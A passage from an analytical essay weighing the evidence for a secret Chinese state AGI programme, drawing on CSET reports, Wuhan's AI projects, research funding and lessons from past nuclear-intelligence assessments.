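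The study also has no comparison group. Ynetnews' *China takes the lead in AI research, prompting concerns over global competition* reported that the 850 papers put China ahead of the United States, but CSET had not counted American papers. A similar search of American research would have found many, since 66 of the papers in the Chinese collection had an author with an American affiliation.

### Wuhan as a test site

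Two years later, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) described the city as a test bed for another route to AGI. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general AI platform" in Wuhan for industry and research. In 2022 a Peking University institute, with Zhu as chief scientist, began work there on a "social simulator", a virtual city in which millions of simulated people interact. Officials could use it to predict the effects of a policy or monitor the movement of crowds.

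Hannas and colleagues argue that AI will learn from the city it helps to run and may develop into AGI as a result. That could happen, but a city that wanted only better traffic management and closer surveillance would also pay for a simulator. According to 肖, the simulator's developers were using it by July 2026 in Wuhan's development zone and for shipping at the Three Gorges, in the same province. They listed its uses as traffic, risk warnings and policy assessment, which fits Explanation B, that the state wants broad AI strength.

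Wuhan's computing power was modest too. Its main AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure refers to the number format commonly used for training, the centre was equivalent to about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The city as a whole expected to reach 75 times that capacity in 2025, but spread across many sites and users.

### From the scientists to the state

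In the Wuhan report, Hannas and colleagues write that AGI is a goal of DeepSeek, other Chinese companies and institutes, "and the national government". The endnote to that sentence cites DeepSeek's description of itself on a website and the study of 850 papers. The first is evidence about a company and the second about scientists, so neither shows what the national government wants.

The report contains better evidence elsewhere. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, published a guide to the AGI projects it wanted to support, including work on social simulation and "humanlike" ways of learning. A vice-minister of science had called in March 2024 for exploring several paths to general AI. These choices by national officials make it hard to argue that the Chinese state has no interest in AGI.

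Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that nobody had exact figures for how much money followed. He estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of government spending on AGI might go to alternatives to large language models, but he based this on the number of items in funding documents, and ten small grants can cost less than one large computer. Science foundations also fund research on many things that their governments don't urgently want.

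The American government has funded similar work. The Defense Department gave Zhu several grants while he was at UCLA, and a Newsweek article cited by Hannas and colleagues puts his American funding at $30 million. In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced more than $2 billion for new kinds of AI. One of its programmes, Machine Common Sense, tried to reproduce what babies understand about objects and people, which is close to what BIGAI later attempted with Tong Tong. Few people would conclude from these grants that the American government was pursuing AGI in 2018. The Chinese grants are somewhat stronger evidence, because the foundation and BIGAI name AGI as the aim.

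No reliable comparison exists of the two countries' spending on this research. An older study of Chinese AI funding by the Science & Technology Policy Institute, an American research centre, found that only the science foundation's grants could be credibly compared with American civilian spending. It estimated that China spent at least $138 million on the comparable and partly comparable programmes.

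### When missing evidence counts

All of this evidence is public, and a government that was serious about AGI might keep its main programme secret. CSET acknowledges that countries do not usually share strategic research. But if a lack of evidence counts as a sign of concealment, no observation could count against the existence of a secret programme.

A lack of evidence counts strongly against a secret AGI programme only if outsiders would probably have noticed one. Suppose an observer starts by giving such a programme a probability of 0.2, and nobody has noticed anything. If the programme would have had a 90 per cent chance of being noticed, the probability falls to about 0.02. If the chance of being noticed was only 30 per cent, the probability falls only to about 0.15.

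A large programme built around today's methods would leave several kinds of trace, though each has an innocent explanation.

| Trace | What outsiders might see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Power demand | A site drawing 150 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips need | An ordinary cloud data centre or a factory |
| Construction | New substations, cooling equipment and guarded buildings in satellite images | A commercial or military computing centre |
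| Chip purchases | Tens of thousands of advanced chips that no known company is using | Smuggling, stockpiling or resale |
| Missing researchers | Leading scientists who stop publishing and attending conferences | Jobs at companies that keep their methods secret |
| Recruitment and contracts | Vague job advertisements and tenders | Other classified work |

A government able to hide its chip purchases would probably hide the building and the staff too, so the five traces are probably not independent. If they were, and each had a 50 per cent chance of being noticed, the chance of missing all five would be about 3 per cent, but the true chance could be much higher.

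A programme might also need few chips. If Zhu is right that AGI requires new ideas more than computing power, a few hundred scientists in an ordinary office building could be working on it. The lack of a giant data centre would then be almost no evidence against a secret programme, and Beijing's limits on chip imports would reveal little about its aims. This objection has some force, but it is weaker because state investors have heavily backed DeepSeek, whose approach depends on the computing power that Zhu thinks is overrated.

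### What nuclear weapons programmes teach

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through American and British journals for responses to a discovery about nuclear fission that he had helped make. He found none, and noticed that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on fission. That April he wrote to Stalin that the silence meant they were working on a bomb. He was right; American physicists had been withholding their papers since 1940. The silence was good evidence because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, so a sudden loss of interest was unlikely. The Soviet government also had separate evidence, because its spies had reported on British bomb research months earlier.

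Rudolf Peierls, a physicist on the British bomb project, tried the same approach on Germany. He checked university lecture lists and found most German physicists in their usual posts, teaching their usual subjects. This suggested, also correctly, that Germany had no crash programme. Many Allied scientists and officials still feared a German bomb until late 1944, when an American mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress the Germans had made.

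American intelligence agencies first underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and later overestimated it. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium by a method that the agencies had largely missed. In October 2002 most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because it was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes that could be used in centrifuges. Energy Department experts thought the tubes were probably for something else, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the main conclusion. The tubes were for rockets, and Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

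A presidential commission later found that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have such weapons. They had explained away the lack of evidence as Iraqi deception, which seemed plausible because Iraq had deceived them before. Someone who assumes that Beijing must be hiding an AGI project could easily make the same mistake. Advanced chips, like the tubes, have more than one use and are easy to fit to a theory that an analyst already holds.

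The 2007 estimate on Iran better distinguished what a country could do from what it was trying to do. In 2005 the agencies had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Two years later they judged, also with high confidence, that it had halted its weapons programme in 2003, although it was still enriching uranium. According to press reports, the new evidence included notes in which Iranian military officers complained about the order to stop. Such notes are much better evidence of intent than a count of centrifuges, because officers are unlikely to complain in private about an order that nobody gave.

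The conclusion depended on how the agencies defined "nuclear weapons program". In a footnote, they limited the term to weapons design and secret uranium work, excluding Iran's declared civilian enrichment. Many readers missed this and thought Iran had stopped enriching uranium. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that most of the coordinated weapons work had ended by 2003 but some activities had continued until 2009. The agencies had been right about the main point, but the halt was less complete than their wording suggested.

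### Is Beijing hiding an AGI project?

Chan offers two arguments against a secret race. The first rests on three indicators of state behaviour (chip imports, centralised computing and closed models). The second is that if Beijing wanted to hide its interest in AGI, it would probably try to stop company founders from talking about it so much. Chinese officials and state-run labs also use the term openly.

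Liang Wenfeng and Zhu's public discussion of AGI is good evidence that Beijing is not hiding its interest in the subject, but weaker evidence that it has no secret project. A government can let most people discuss a subject while a few work on it in secret. Silencing the founders would also attract attention, as the American physicists' silence did in 1942, so a government that knew this history would let them keep talking.

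The indicators have a similar weakness because they describe the whole country. Liang thought one of the biggest models would need 50,000 top chips. China added far more chips than that in 2024, though most were less powerful. The state could reserve a small share of the country's chips for one secret site while the rest stayed scattered and Chinese companies kept publishing their models. Chan's evidence is therefore strong against a mobilisation of the whole economy but much weaker against a single hidden lab.

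At least one Chinese AI lab is already partly hidden. Qiyuan Lab in Beijing is led by a major general in the Chinese military, according to China Brief's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push*. Most of its employees do not seem to mention their jobs on recruitment sites, which suggests that some of the work is sensitive. But outsiders can often tell that a sensitive project exists without learning what it is for. Qiyuan's job advertisements showed that it was expanding its research on connecting brains to computers, and the military published the AI contract awards that McFaul and colleagues studied.

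An AGI programme would be harder to recognise than a nuclear one. A plant that enriches uranium to weapons grade has few civilian uses, and inspectors can detect tiny particles of the uranium. A data centre that trains a frontier model looks much like one used for online shopping, and the same building can do both in one week. A state could most easily hide an AGI project inside a company that already had the chips, the staff and a public reason to use them. Satellite images could show the data centre but not who had set the project's goal.

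A lack of publications is also weaker evidence of a secret government programme than it was in 1942. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or design, and cited competition as one of the reasons. Someone reasoning as Flyorov did might have wrongly inferred that the American government had taken over the research. If leading Chinese researchers stopped publishing, they too might only be protecting a product from competitors.

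Secrecy would also be harder today than in 1942. Governments then controlled the uranium and could draft the physicists, whereas private companies now hold most of the best chips and employ most of the best AI researchers. A secret programme that wanted to compete would have to take both from them. Investors, suppliers and colleagues would probably notice if a large part of DeepSeek's team disappeared. A similar disappearance would probably be even more noticeable in the United States, where staff move between labs and often talk to journalists. Washington did keep the purpose of the Manhattan Project from most of Congress, even though the project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. However, it was not competing with companies that were trying to build the same bomb.

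A secret Chinese programme on the scale of the biggest American labs is therefore unlikely. A smaller one, with a few hundred researchers and several thousand chips, could easily exist without leaving public evidence. It would matter most if AGI depended more on a new idea than on computing power.

### What American intelligence agencies say

Intelligence agencies can use intercepted messages and human sources, which public researchers lack. The American agencies judged in their March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They use "almost certainly" for probabilities of 95 per cent or more. They said China's aims for AI included smart cities, mass surveillance, health care, scientific innovation and intelligent weapons.

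This passage does not mention AGI. The agencies were confident that Beijing wanted to lead in AI, but a country could become the most influential AI power by selling useful models worldwide. The list of uses fits Explanation B better than Explanation A. The 2030 date is also the deadline in China's 2017 plan, so the judgement may be based as much on a public document as on secret sources.

The omission is some evidence against a crash programme, because the agencies would have had good reason to mention one if they had been confident that Beijing was running it. The US-China commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI four months earlier, and DeepSeek had alarmed Washington in January. But the published assessment is a short summary that leaves out classified findings, and officials might have withheld such a finding to protect a source. The Pentagon's AGI committee, which is due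 to report by the end of January 2027, may give a more specific answer.
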